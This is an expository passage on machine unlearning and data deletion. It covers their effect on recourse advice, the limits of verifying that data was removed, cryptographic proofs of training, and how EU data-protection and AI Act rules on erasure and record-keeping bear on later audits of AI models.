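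They tried deleting each training record by itself, kept the deletion that invalidated the most advice, then looked for the best second record to delete along with it, and so on up to 14 records. For the linear model, deleting about five records invalidated up to 95 percent of the advice. For the other model, it took about nine. The paper's abstract gives the number of deletions as two and its introduction gives it as one, so the figures above, which come from the results section, are safer to rely on.

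A few deletions can make much of the advice fail because the usual methods for generating it stop as soon as an applicant's score passes the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 600 and the advice brings every applicant's score to between 600 and 600.5. If a deletion lowers all scores by 0.6, all the advice fails, although the scores have changed by only about a tenth of a percent.

For linear regression, Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that deleting record *i* can change the score of a person with details *x* by at most the length of *x* times the length of

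$$d_i = (X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_i\,\frac{r_i}{1-h_i}$$

This is the shift in the model's parameters when record *i* is deleted. The matrix $X^{\top}X$ serves as the Hessian, $r_i$ is the model's error on the record, and $h_i$ measures how unusual the record is. The most damaging deletions therefore tend to be those of unusual records that the model fits poorly.

Deleting records at random invalidated much less advice than worst-case deletion in every comparison, and a bank's customers don't normally coordinate their requests to do the most damage. Removing the 15 most damaging records before training lowered the worst-case invalidation rate by no more than 6 percentage points, which suggests that deleting other records could do nearly as much damage.

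Pawelczyk and colleagues expect that training with differential privacy would keep advice valid for longer, because it limits how much any one record can change the model. They did not test this. If they are right, differential privacy, which makes a model harder to trace to its data, would also help its explanations stay valid.

### Advice built to survive deletions

Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation...*, propose giving people slightly more demanding advice that survives a limited number of deletions. They look for the smallest change that would still succeed after the removal of any *k* training records:

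$$\min_x \|x-x_0\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad f_w(x)\ge 0 \ \text{ for every removal } w \text{ of } k \text{ records}$$

Here $x_0$ describes the person now, *x* describes the person after following the advice, and $f_w$ is the model retrained after removal *w*. With 1,000 training records and *k* = 5, there are about 8 trillion possible removals, so nobody could retrain a model for each.

Krishna and colleagues use influence functions instead. For each training record, they estimate how much its deletion would lower the person's new score. These estimates are additive, so the worst combination consists of the *k* records with the largest effects. If the five largest reductions are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the advice has to bring the score 0.9 above the threshold.

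For logistic regression, the paper proves that the extra change required of the person is at most proportional to *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of deleted records and *n* is the number of training records. Advice that stays valid after five deletions from a dataset of 100,000 should therefore require little more change than ordinary advice does. The table compares the average size of the change under the paper's method and under the standard method that requires the smallest change. Size is the straight-line distance between the person's details before and after the change.

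| Dataset | Logistic regression, standard | Logistic regression, robust | Neural network, standard | Neural network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.82 | 1.35 | 1.18 | 2.76 |
| COMPAS (bail decisions) | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 3.07 |
| Adult (census data) | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 4.06 |

For logistic regression, the extra effort was 10 to 12 percent on the two larger datasets and 65 percent on German Credit, which has only 1,000 records. For neural networks, people would have to change two to four times as much.

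Krishna and colleagues tested the advice by removing a random 0.5 to 5 percent of the training records and retraining, 100 times for each setting. Random removal is closer to the typical case than the worst case that Pawelczyk and colleagues searched for. With logistic regression, the robust advice remained valid in almost every setting. Advice from the standard method that recommends the smallest changes failed significantly more often than the rest, even after removing 0.5 percent of the records, which for German Credit means at most five people. Ordinary deletion requests can therefore invalidate advice that only just clears the threshold.

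The results for neural networks varied by dataset, and Krishna and colleagues concede that their proof relies on strong assumptions for these models. They removed records at random, so their experiments don't show how well the advice would work after the most damaging deletions.

Robust advice can still fail if more people than expected ask for deletion. An applicant who then complains needs an auditor to find out whether the advice was wrong from the start or became wrong later. To do that, the auditor needs the model the bank was using when it gave the advice.

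### Evidence that disappears

After unlearning, the model that produced a past output no longer exists unless someone kept a copy. An auditor can ask the current model the same question, but a better answer doesn't show what caused the bad one. The auditor can also no longer score the deleted training examples, as in the OLMo case.

Storing gradients in advance, as UTrace does, solves only part of the problem, because tracing also requires the saved checkpoints. Those checkpoints still carry the influence of the deleted data. An operator that promised to remove this influence from every model it holds would have to delete them, which would make the stored gradients mostly useless.

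Unlearning can also produce evidence. Traceback systems already use it to clear innocent contributors, and every deletion request an operator honors results in a new model that can be compared with the old one. An auditor with access to both can give them the same prompts and see which behaviors changed. This is close to a leave-one-out experiment that the operator had to run anyway. It should work better for large groups of records than for single ones, because retraining also introduces random differences between the models.

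Keeping both models puts the deleted data at risk, however. To check that unlearning had taken place, Wang, Liu and Tian (2025), in *TAPE*, trained a network to reconstruct deleted images from the differences between the two models' outputs. Anyone else with access to both models could try the same.

Unlearning can also repair a model. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) mentions studies that used it to weaken backdoors and defend against poisoned data. An operator that identifies poisoned images could make the model unlearn them instead of retraining from scratch. The operator should first copy the model and the images, because a successful repair removes the behavior that investigators would need to study. Song and colleagues also warn that people can abuse deletion requests to conceal tampering.

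### Why a model can't prove that data is absent

A person who asks for deletion may want proof that it happened. The operator could show the new model's parameters and say it trained the model without the person's data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that inspecting the parameters cannot confirm this, because different datasets can produce the same parameters.

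For example, suppose a model with one parameter learns the mean of some numbers by moving, at each training step, toward the average of a small batch. A batch containing 2 and 6 moves it exactly as far as a batch containing 3 and 5, because both average 4. No one can tell from the resulting parameter which batch the operator used. Matching batches are harder to find for a network with millions of parameters, but its training steps also follow an average over a batch. Thudi and colleagues found different batches that produced nearly the same step for standard models and datasets.

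Some definitions of unlearning only require the model's parameters to be close to those of a retrained model. If a dataset without the person's record could have produced the existing model, the operator meets any such definition without doing anything.

The operator might offer a training log instead. In a scheme called proof of learning, the log lists the checkpoints, batches and training settings. A verifier repeats individual steps and checks that each leads approximately to the next checkpoint. The match doesn't have to be exact because different hardware rounds numbers differently. But a log that listed different records would pass the same check if they produced nearly the same step. Someone who stole a finished model would find it hard to invent a whole log, but the operator has the real one and would need to change only the steps that used the deleted record.

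Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim an operator can make about unlearning is that it ran a particular algorithm. The same is true of differential privacy. Nobody can tell from a published mean whether the office added noise to it, because differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produced the mean.

An unchanged model also does not prove that the operator ignored a deletion request. If two patients contributed identical records and one of them asks for deletion, an honest operator who retrains correctly may still end up with almost the same model as before.

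Later papers question how easily an operator could pass off one batch as another in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that the deception depends on the verifier blaming small mismatches on hardware and software. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites work showing that exact matches are unrealistic when computers use fixed-point numbers. It also proves that suitable substitute data becomes rarer as the verifier tolerates less error.

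For linear regression and one-layer networks, the amount of such data shrinks in proportion to the tolerance. A more general bound is the tolerance raised to the power (*d* − *r*)/2, where *d* is the number of values in a record and *r* is the number of directions in which changing the record hardly affects training. If *d* − *r* is 20, cutting the tolerance to a tenth makes the bound 10 billion times smaller. A verifier who can reproduce training very precisely therefore has a much stronger check. But the finished parameters alone remain inconclusive, and an operator could search for the rare matches that may still exist.

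### Testing whether unlearning worked

In some tests, contributors put specially marked examples into their data before training, then check after deletion whether the model still reacts to the marks. Wang and colleagues' TAPE paper points out that contributors would have to plan for this before training, when few of them expect to ask for deletion.

Markers also provide little evidence about the real examples. In a test with handwritten digits, the model stopped reacting to the marks but still classified about 80 percent of the genuine deleted images correctly. The reaction to the marks can therefore vanish before the model changes much on real data. The 80 percent accuracy doesn't show that the model remembered the deleted images, because it did about as well on test images. TAPE needs no markers and was at least 4.5 times as fast as marker-based tests, but it depends on the model's outputs,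 which the operator controls.

Such dependence is a serious weakness. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) show that an operator can make output-based tests accept a model from which it has removed nothing, with a success rate of about 97 percent on image classifiers. Their own test compares the internal activity of the original and unlearned models, both on the deleted images and on similar images the operator kept. It gave the right verdict in about 95 to 99 percent of cases on average, and rejected more than 99 percent of the deceptive submissions.

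The internal test requires the original model, the deleted images and a guarantee that the submitted model is the one in use. The main experiments removed a whole class or a tenth of the images, which should be easier to detect than the removal of one person's record. Because the test measures change, it might reject an honest deletion when near copies of the deleted record remain.

Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, studied what evidence an operator could offer after unlearning part of a language model's training data. They compare the probabilities that the two models give to each token of an answer:

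$$G = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\big[\log p_0(y_t) - \log p_u(y_t)\big]$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability under the original model, $p_u$ is the probability under the unlearned one, and *A* is the set of tokens in the answer. If the original model gives every token a probability of 0.5 and the unlearned model gives each 0.005, the gap *G* is about 4.6. If the gap is large for deleted data and near zero for everything else, the operator has evidence that it changed the right thing.

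On a benchmark of questions about invented authors, eight of eleven unlearning methods produced such evidence. But no method produced it and also did all three of these things: forget the data, keep the model's other knowledge, and avoid revealing to outsiders which data the operator had deleted.

Tiwary and colleagues improved all the methods by training the model to widen the gap where necessary and then filtering its answers. The filter drafts answers with the original model and rejects those for which the gap is large, so the operator still runs a model influenced by the deleted data. The filter may be enough to keep the data out of the answers, but a person who asked for deletion could reasonably object. The operator also computes the evidence itself, so the person has to trust the calculation.

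Another approach tests the unlearning algorithm instead of one particular deletion, which fits Thudi and colleagues' conclusion. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, adapted privacy-auditing methods. They set aside some batches of data, trained a model on a random half of those batches along with the rest of the data, and then had the algorithm unlearn that half. The auditor sees only the resulting model and guesses which of the batches it was trained on. If unlearning works, the guesses should be barely more accurate than chance.

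Repeating this many times gives a lower bound on epsilon (ε), which here measures how easily someone could tell the unlearned model from one trained without the data. Two algorithms with proven guarantees had very small lower bounds. Algorithms without such guarantees, such as continuing to train on the remaining data, often had bounds above 50. At ε = 50, some outcomes could be about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, so these algorithms had clearly not removed the data's influence.

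A low bound doesn't prove that an algorithm works, because a better auditor might guess more accurately. The test also requires many training runs, which would be very expensive for a large language model. And an operator could pass the test with a good algorithm, then use a cheaper one for real deletion requests.

Operators have a reason to skip unlearning or do it less thoroughly, because it usually makes a model less accurate and users can't easily see whether it happened. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes both points and cites two companies, Everalbum and Clearview AI, that kept personal data after people had explicitly asked them to delete it. In the paper's economic model, the loss in accuracy is proportional to the square of the share of data deleted, divided by epsilon, which is larger when unlearning is less thorough. Doubling the share deleted therefore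 quadruples the loss, unless the operator accepts a larger epsilon.

In this model, an auditor runs several tests, each of which may miss a violation, and fines the operator for failing any of them. Lin and colleagues prove that audits are more cost-effective when the auditor announces in advance how intensively it will inspect. They also find that the auditor can sometimes inspect less when deletion requests increase, because operators then unlearn less thoroughly and are easier to catch. Both results assume that the tests detect weak unlearning at a known rate. An operator that can fool output-based tests would undermine that assumption.

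### Sealed models and committed records

An operator could keep evidence by storing an encrypted copy of the model before each round of unlearning. It could split the key with a regulator so that neither could open the copy alone. It would also need to record which version of the model gave each answer. An auditor could then reproduce a past output or check whether the bank's advice had once been correct. The tests by Zhou and colleagues and by Tiwary and colleagues also need the earlier model.

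A sealed copy of the model may still be able to reproduce some of the deleted examples, though it doesn't restore the examples themselves. In the talk *Auditing Privacy in Machine Learning*, Bellet (2025) stresses that models trained on personal data generally can't be considered anonymous. Whether an operator may keep such a copy depends partly on legal exceptions to the duty to erase. The risk grows as copies accumulate, and an operator that unlearns every month would have twelve after a year, so each copy should have a fixed expiry date.

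Dividing the training data could make this easier. Thudi and colleagues describe SISA, a method that trains a separate model on each part of the data and combines the models' answers. A deletion then affects only one of these models, so the operator would have to retrain and seal only that one.

The cryptographic commitments suggested for UTrace would also make training logs more trustworthy. During training, the operator would publish commitments to its dataset, batches and checkpoints. If it later presented the same checkpoints with different batches, it would contradict its own record. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a similar system, ZkAudit, in which a model provider commits to its training data and parameters and proves that the parameters came from training on that data. Auditors can later ask the provider to compute other facts about the data or the model.

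A commitment proves that an entry hasn't changed, but not that the entry was true when the operator made it. It also can't recover a deleted record. With suitable labels, it could show investigators that one contributor's records disappeared shortly before an audit and whom to ask about them, but not what the records contained.

An operator could also review unusual deletion requests before acting on them, such as those about data already under investigation. Nobody seems to know how often such a review would catch tampering, but it would certainly delay some honest people. Google alone received 3.2 million requests under the right to be forgotten between 2014 and 2019, according to Lin and colleagues. A review that wrongly flagged one request in a thousand would have delayed about 3,200.

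If the review looked for records with a large influence on the model, it would most often delay requests from people whose data is unusual. A better rule might be to preserve a sealed copy of the model when a request looks suspicious, and then carry out the deletion on time. The person would not have to justify the request, and investigators would still have the earlier model.

### Proofs of training

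A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. In principle, an operator could use one to prove that it produced a model by running a stated algorithm on a committed dataset, and that the dataset doesn't include a certain record, without showing anyone the data or the model. Thudi and colleagues consider this kind of claim auditable.

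Confidential-DPproof, which Bellet helped develop, uses such proofs to certify DP training. They show that the trainer carried out the private algorithm correctly, whereas the privacy attacks described earlier can only disprove a claimed epsilon. In January 2025, Bellet described the system as practical for models with up to about 10,000 parameters. The small image classifier in Fu and colleagues' attribution experiment had about 600,000, and VaultGemma has about 1 billion.

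Other systems have the same problem. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that the Kaizen system needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. They also report that proofs of differentially private training can take around 100 hours even on CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, and that proving every step of a large language model's training remains impractical.

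An operator might prove that each calculation in an unlearning procedure was correct while concealing the influence of the deleted data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs of unlearning that protect against two known ways of doing this by substituting one batch of data for another.

Liang and colleagues made proofs for language models much faster by leaving training out of the proof. The operator commits to the finished model before the auditor chooses any texts, so the operator can't adjust the model to them. The operator then proves how well the committed model predicts those texts. Proving the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second.

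This can help a person who asked for deletion. The auditor could choose the deleted text, and the operator would have to prove how well its model predicts that text. An unusually good prediction would suggest that the model had memorized the text, perhaps from another copy. But a poor prediction would not prove that the operator had removed the text, because Liang and colleagues' system doesn't establish which data trained the model. For a large language model, the alternative is to have an auditor with confidential access to the data repeat the training, which costs as much as another full run.

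## European law: duties to erase data and duties to keep records

The law partly determines whether an operator may keep an old model or the data behind it, and two European Union laws matter most. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 limits how long organizations may keep personal data and gives people a right to have it erased. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of certain AI systems to document them and give authorities access to the training data. Its record-keeping duties cover documents about the data, but not the data itself. A developer can therefore often erase a training record without breaking either law, even if an auditor would have needed it.

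### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to both laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The AI part became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mostly gave the EU more time. The delay does affect auditors, however, because the postponed duties include keeping documentation.

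The GDPR part of the Digital Omnibus is still a proposal. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Parliament had not yet agreed its own, and the two can't begin negotiating until it does. The GDPR's existing rules on erasure therefore still apply in December 2026.

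### The right to erasure and its exceptions

The storage limitation principle in Article 5 of the GDPR allows an organization to keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. It may keep the data longer if it uses the data solely for research, statistics or archiving in the public interest, with safeguards. A hospital that monitors a diagnostic model for errors has a specific purpose that may justify keeping some training data. The possibility that someone will audit the model one day is a much weaker reason.

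Article 17 lets people demand erasure in several situations, for example when the organization no longer needs the data, or when they withdraw their consent and the organization has no other legal basis. The organization normally has one month to respond. The right does not apply where the organization needs the data for one of a few listed reasons. The two that matter most for audits are complying with a legal obligation and establishing, exercising or defending legal claims.

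These exceptions limit what a person can demand, but they don't require anyone to keep data. A developer facing a lawsuit may refuse an erasure request because the data is evidence. If the evidence would hurt its case, the developer may prefer to grant the request, and nothing in Article 17 prevents that. A duty to preserve the data has to come from another law, a court or a regulator.

### When a model holds personal data

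Erasing the stored records may not be enough if the trained model also contains personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded that a trained model is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set, either directly from the model or through queries, is insignificant. Whoever assesses this must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

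Authorities judge this case by case. They can look at how the developer selected the data, whether it trained with differential privacy, and how well the model resisted attacks that try to extract records or detect whose data was in the training set. The EDPB set no maximum epsilon or attack success rate, so a developer can't be sure in advance that an authority will accept its model.

Privacy protection during training can help auditors. If a model is anonymous, erasure requests don't apply to it, and the developer can keep the version that misbehaved. A model that has memorized records is more likely to need changing after an erasure request, which would alter the evidence. But a privacy guarantee that covers only individual records may not be enough to make a model anonymous, because one patient may have contributed many records.

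The EDPB also considered unlawfully trained models. If the developer anonymizes such a model before deployment, the earlier violation should not affect the lawfulness of its later use. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains that authorities otherwise have discretion over the remedy, which can include fines, temporary limits on use or erasure of the data. The Opinion also allows authorities to order the erasure of the whole model when milder measures would not suffice. Such an order would destroy the main evidence for any later investigation of the model's behavior, unless the authority first secured a copy.

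### What the AI Act makes developers keep

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems have sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants, or are part of certain regulated products. General-purpose models, such as large language models, can perform many tasks. A company that builds a hiring tool on a language model may have to follow both sets of rules.

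| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance (Article 10) | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Keeping documentation for 10 years (Article 18) | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Giving authorities access to training data (Article 74) | Providers of high-risk systems | August 2026, but of little use before the dates above |
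| Deleting sensitive data used to correct bias (Article 4a, formerly 10) | Anyone who uses this permission | July 2026 |
| Publishing a summary of training content (Article 53) | Providers of general-purpose models | August 2025 |

Article 10 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to manage the system's training, validation and test data properly. This includes recording where the data came from, how people labeled and cleaned it, and what the provider did to find and reduce bias. The data has to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

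Article 18 requires the provider to keep its technical documentation for 10 years after the system goes on the market. For a model that interprets X-rays, the documentation would describe where the X-rays came from, how they were selected and how they were labeled, but it would not have to include the X-rays themselves. An auditor could learn from it that two radiologists were supposed to check every label, but not whether a particular label was correct.

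Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products on sale, full access to the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems where they need it for their work. Providers may have to arrange remote access. Authorities can demand source code only if tests based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient. Article 74 sets no minimum period for keeping the data, and it gives no access to journalists or independent researchers.

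The date in the table is also misleading, because Article 74 has applied since August 2, 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until the later dates. Until then, an authority would find it hard to use its powers over high-risk systems. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

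### Sensitive data used to correct bias

To find out whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, a provider may need to know people's ethnic origin, which the GDPR specially protects. The AI Act permits the provider to use this data in exceptional cases, when other data, such as synthetic data, would not work. The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The Omnibus moved this rule from Article 10(5) to the new Article 4a and extended the permission to other AI systems and models, and to organizations that use high-risk systems.

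Suppose a company collects the ethnic origin of 5,000 job applicants and finds that its model rejects 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another. It adjusts the model, confirms that the gap has closed and deletes the data. A year later, an auditor can read why the company needed the data, because Article 4a requires a record of the reason. The company could also keep the totals if they identify nobody, but the auditor couldn't use them to check whether the model still disadvantages older women in one of the groups.

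Article 4a also forbids the provider from transmitting the sensitive data to other parties or giving them access to it. Read literally, this excludes an outside auditor even before the data is deleted. It's unclear how the rule fits with Article 74, which grants authorities full access to the training data. A regulator could argue that its statutory access is separate, but this isn't stated in the text. A private auditor would have a weaker argument and might have to give the company a test to run and accept the results.

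The deletion rule covers data that a provider processes under this permission. It is not a general order to delete training data after use.

### General-purpose models

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content. The Commission's July 2025 template calls for, among other things, the names of large public datasets and a list of the most heavily used web domains. An auditor could learn from the summary that a model was trained on a certain health forum, but not which posts were used. The provider also has to keep technical documentation that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can request. Neither duty requires the provider to preserve the training text.

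The Omnibus did not postpone these duties, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) notes. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office a power close to what auditors want. Under Article 75a, the Office can order a company to retain all data and documents that the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance. This power covers AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, except those related to the products listed in Annex I of the Act, such as medical devices. It also covers AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. A chatbot from a leading AI developer would typically be covered.

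An order of this kind could override an erasure request, although under Article 2(7) the AI Act generally leaves the GDPR unaffected. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data that an organization is legally obliged to process. A specific order to keep certain records would probably create such an obligation. For an order to keep an entire training set, this may depend on whether the AI Office can show that it needs the whole set.

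### A hospital model and one patient's scans

Suppose a hospital in Germany trains a model to detect pneumonia on 100,000 chest X-rays and sells it to other hospitals as a medical device. Forty of the scans show the same woman, who has a rare implant and consented to this use. A software error labeled all 40 as healthy. The model later misses pneumonia in a man with the same implant, and he suffers serious harm. When the hospital traces the mistake back to the training data, her scans rank as the most influential.

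*If she withdraws her consent before anyone suspects a fault,* she has the right to have the training copies erased. The AI Act doesn't yet impose high-risk duties on medical devices, and Article 18 would not cover the scans anyway. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to keep technical documentation for at least 10 years, but these records are also mainly documents. The hospital might argue that an authority's right to full access implies a duty to keep the data. That argument looks weak, because the GDPR's exception requires an actual legal obligation to process the data.

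The original scans would remain in her medical file, which German law requires the hospital to keep for 10 years after treatment. But the wrong labels exist only in the training set, so after erasure an investigator could look at the same images and still not see the labeling error that caused the fault.

*If she asks after the man has been harmed,* the hospital may refuse to erase the 40 scans and their labels, because they are evidence for a legal claim. Article 17 does not limit this exception to the hospital's own defense, so the man's claim could arguably count too. The exception covers only what the claim requires, so it would hardly justify keeping her address in the training set or refusing unrelated requests from other patients.

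However, the hospital may want to grant her request, since the labels could prove its mistake. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer investigating a serious incident must inform the authority before altering the device in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. These rules protect the model more clearly than the training data. They also refer to changes made during an investigation, and the hospital could claim that it was only honoring an erasure request.

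Product liability law gives companies some reason to keep evidence. A new EU directive covers products, including software, placed on the market after December 9, 2026. If a company fails to comply with a court order to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, the court must presume that the product was defective. But the hospital could argue that erased labels are no longer at its disposal. National rules on destroying evidence may close this gap, but they differ between countries.

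If a court or regulator orders the hospital to preserve or hand over the scans, the order prevails over her erasure request because it places the hospital under a clear legal obligation. A medical-device regulator can already demand the information it needs. Access to training data under the AI Act will not be available until August 2028 at the earliest, and the AI Office cannot use its new retention power because the model is a medical device. An order that arrives after a lawful erasure cannot bring the labels back.

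*Her request may also apply to the model.* A classifier that returns only the probability of pneumonia reveals much less than a language model that can recite text. But someone with her scan might still be able to tell that it was in the training set, particularly with 40 scans from one person. If the model isn't anonymous under the EDPB's test, the hospital may have to make it unlearn her data or retrain it. The hospital could seal a copy of the old model for the man's claim on the same grounds that it could seal the scans. Neither the GDPR nor the Opinion specifies how much retraining an ordinary erasure request can require when the original training was lawful.

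*When the claim and any investigation are over,* the hospital no longer has that reason to refuse erasure and must delete the scans, the labels and any sealed model that still contains her data. Deletion could be years away, because the new directive generally allows claims for up to 10 years after a product goes on the market. The mere possibility of a lawsuit would be a poor reason to keep her data for that whole period.

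By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws such as the Medical Device Regulation already provide protection equivalent to the AI Act's. It may then limit the Act's duties for those products, including the documentation duty in Article 18.

### Are stored gradients personal data?

The hospital might erase the woman's scans but keep compressed gradients from training so that it can still trace the fault. Keeping the gradients would respect her rights only if they are not personal data or an exception covers them.

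The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. Each gradient comes from one patient's scan and label, so it probably relates to that patient. It is harder to determine whether anyone could realistically link it to her.

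If the hospital keeps an index of which gradient belongs to which patient, the gradients are almost certainly personal data. Without an index, they may still be personal data, because anyone who has a patient's scan and can read the stored record can match the two, as with UTrace. The hospital itself can do this, since the patient's medical file still contains the scan.

The answer may be different for a server that holds only a secret share of the gradients. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court held that pseudonymized data, which has had the identifying details removed, may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot realistically identify the person. Several servers could still combine their shares, and the law doesn't specify precisely how unlikely this must be for a share not to count as personal data. A single noisy gradient for the whole hospital would more plausibly count as anonymous.

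The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have narrowed the GDPR's definition of personal data, which could have helped operators who hold such shares, but the Council decided to keep the existing definition. The digital rights network EDRi had welcomed the same choice in an earlier draft (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). Unless the final negotiations change this, courts and authorities will have to decide case by case whether gradients are personal data.

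If the hospital has no index, it also may not know which gradients to delete. Article 11 of the GDPR exempts an organization from handling erasure requests when it can show that it can't identify the person, unless that person supplies information that makes identification possible. The woman could submit a copy of her scan, and the hospital could look for the matching gradients using the same technique that threatens her privacy.

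### LAION-5B

The German nonprofit LAION published the well-known dataset LAION-5B in 2022 and later withdrew it for good reasons. It contained links to 5.85 billion images on the web and their captions, but not the images themselves. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. Because the dataset was public, outsiders could examine the data those generators had learned from.

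Several audits relied on LAION-5B. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared captions from an earlier LAION dataset with those from the English part of LAION-5B, and found that the rate of hateful content rose by about 12 percent as the data grew. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) selected 350,000 of the most frequently repeated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and had the model generate 500 images from each caption. The model produced near copies of about 100 of the training images, which the researchers could recognize because they had the originals.

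In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, and outside specialists confirmed about 1,000 of them. Thiel could audit the dataset because it was open. LAION took it offline because of his findings, so others could no longer access it that way. Copies that people had already downloaded remained in circulation, as did the models trained on them.

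Human Rights Watch found a different problem in 2024, when it identified personal photos of 170 children in Brazil and later of 190 in Australia. Some captions or links contained the children's names. Before the first report, it had reviewed fewer than 6,000 images, less than 0.0001 percent of the dataset, so the full number is probably far higher. LAION confirmed the first finding and promised to remove the photos. It also said that children and their guardians were responsible for taking such photos off the internet.

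LAION published a cleaned version of the dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organizations, a method that found illegal material without anyone at LAION looking at the images. It also removed the links to children's photos that Human Rights Watch had reported. The new version contains about 5.5 billion links and captions, so auditors can still study most of the original dataset and repeat many of the earlier statistical analyses.

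The cleaned version lacks about 320 million of the original links, so it is a less complete record of what earlier models trained on. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new version and remove the missing links, but can't tell why a particular link is missing. This protects the victims, because fewer than 1 in 100,000 of the missing links were on the child-protection lists. An auditor also can't use the new version to check whether a harmful output from an older model came from the removed material. Many of the remaining links will stop working over time, since LAION never stored the images.

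Removing the abuse material was clearly right, and a public dataset was the wrong place to preserve evidence of it. An authorized child-protection organization could keep the few records an investigation might need. The family photos are a less extreme case, but an auditor could also investigate most questions about them without publishing the children's names and pictures.

### Audit and erasure as pretexts

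Data protection advocates have reason to worry that audits could become an excuse for keeping data. Under the Council's position on the GDPR, companies could generally rely on a "legitimate interest" to process personal data in the context of AI. The privacy group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that this would let companies use almost any personal data they hold, including old chats and social media posts, without asking for consent. White describes the change more mildly, as a clarification of the legal basis that includes a need for safeguards.

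noyb's objection concerns AI in general and does not mention audits. But a company could describe the storage of old training data for future audits as processing in the context of AI. The legal basis also affects erasure. A person who withdraws consent can usually demand deletion if there is no other legal basis, whereas a person who objects to processing under a legitimate interest can lose if the company has overriding grounds. A company might claim that auditing is such a ground, then use the retained data to train its next model. Health data has additional protection, so a legitimate interest alone would not be enough for the hospital's scans.

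Auditors, conversely, worry that a developer could destroy evidence and say that privacy law required it. A developer could plausibly cite storage limitation as its reason for deleting an entire training set shortly after a model goes on sale. Investigators would then have to show that the developer expected a claim or an inquiry, which is difficult without internal messages. In US copyright cases, authors suing OpenAI learned that in 2022, before the lawsuits began, it had deleted two datasets of books that it said it had stopped using. The case shows how a dispute about training data can turn into a dispute about why the data was deleted, although this deletion had nothing to do with erasure requests.

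Auditors have the stronger case when an operator deletes a whole dataset, while privacy advocates have the stronger case when one person asks for erasure. Most faults that come from training data involve many records, so an audit can usually do without one person's data. The woman with the implant is an exception because her scans are the suspected cause. An operator that wants to keep everyone's data should therefore have to explain why a smaller set would not be enough.

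### Restricted retention and supervised access

Under restricted retention, the operator keeps the data but can use it only for the investigation. Article 18 of the GDPR already provides for something similar in some situations, such as when a person needs their data for a legal claim and the organization would otherwise delete it. The organization may then store the data, but it needs that person's consent to use it for anything other than legal claims and a few other purposes. The article does not clearly cover a company that keeps data for its own defense or for someone else's claim, but the company would still have to limit its use of the data to that purpose.

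The hospital could seal the 40 scans, their labels, the relevant gradients and the old model, and delete the woman's data everywhere else. The safeguards suggested for sealed models, a split key and an expiry date, would work here too, and the regulator could extend the date if someone showed that the case was still open. The hospital would still hold her data against her wishes, and a theft would still expose her, but the hospital could no longer train a new model on her scans.

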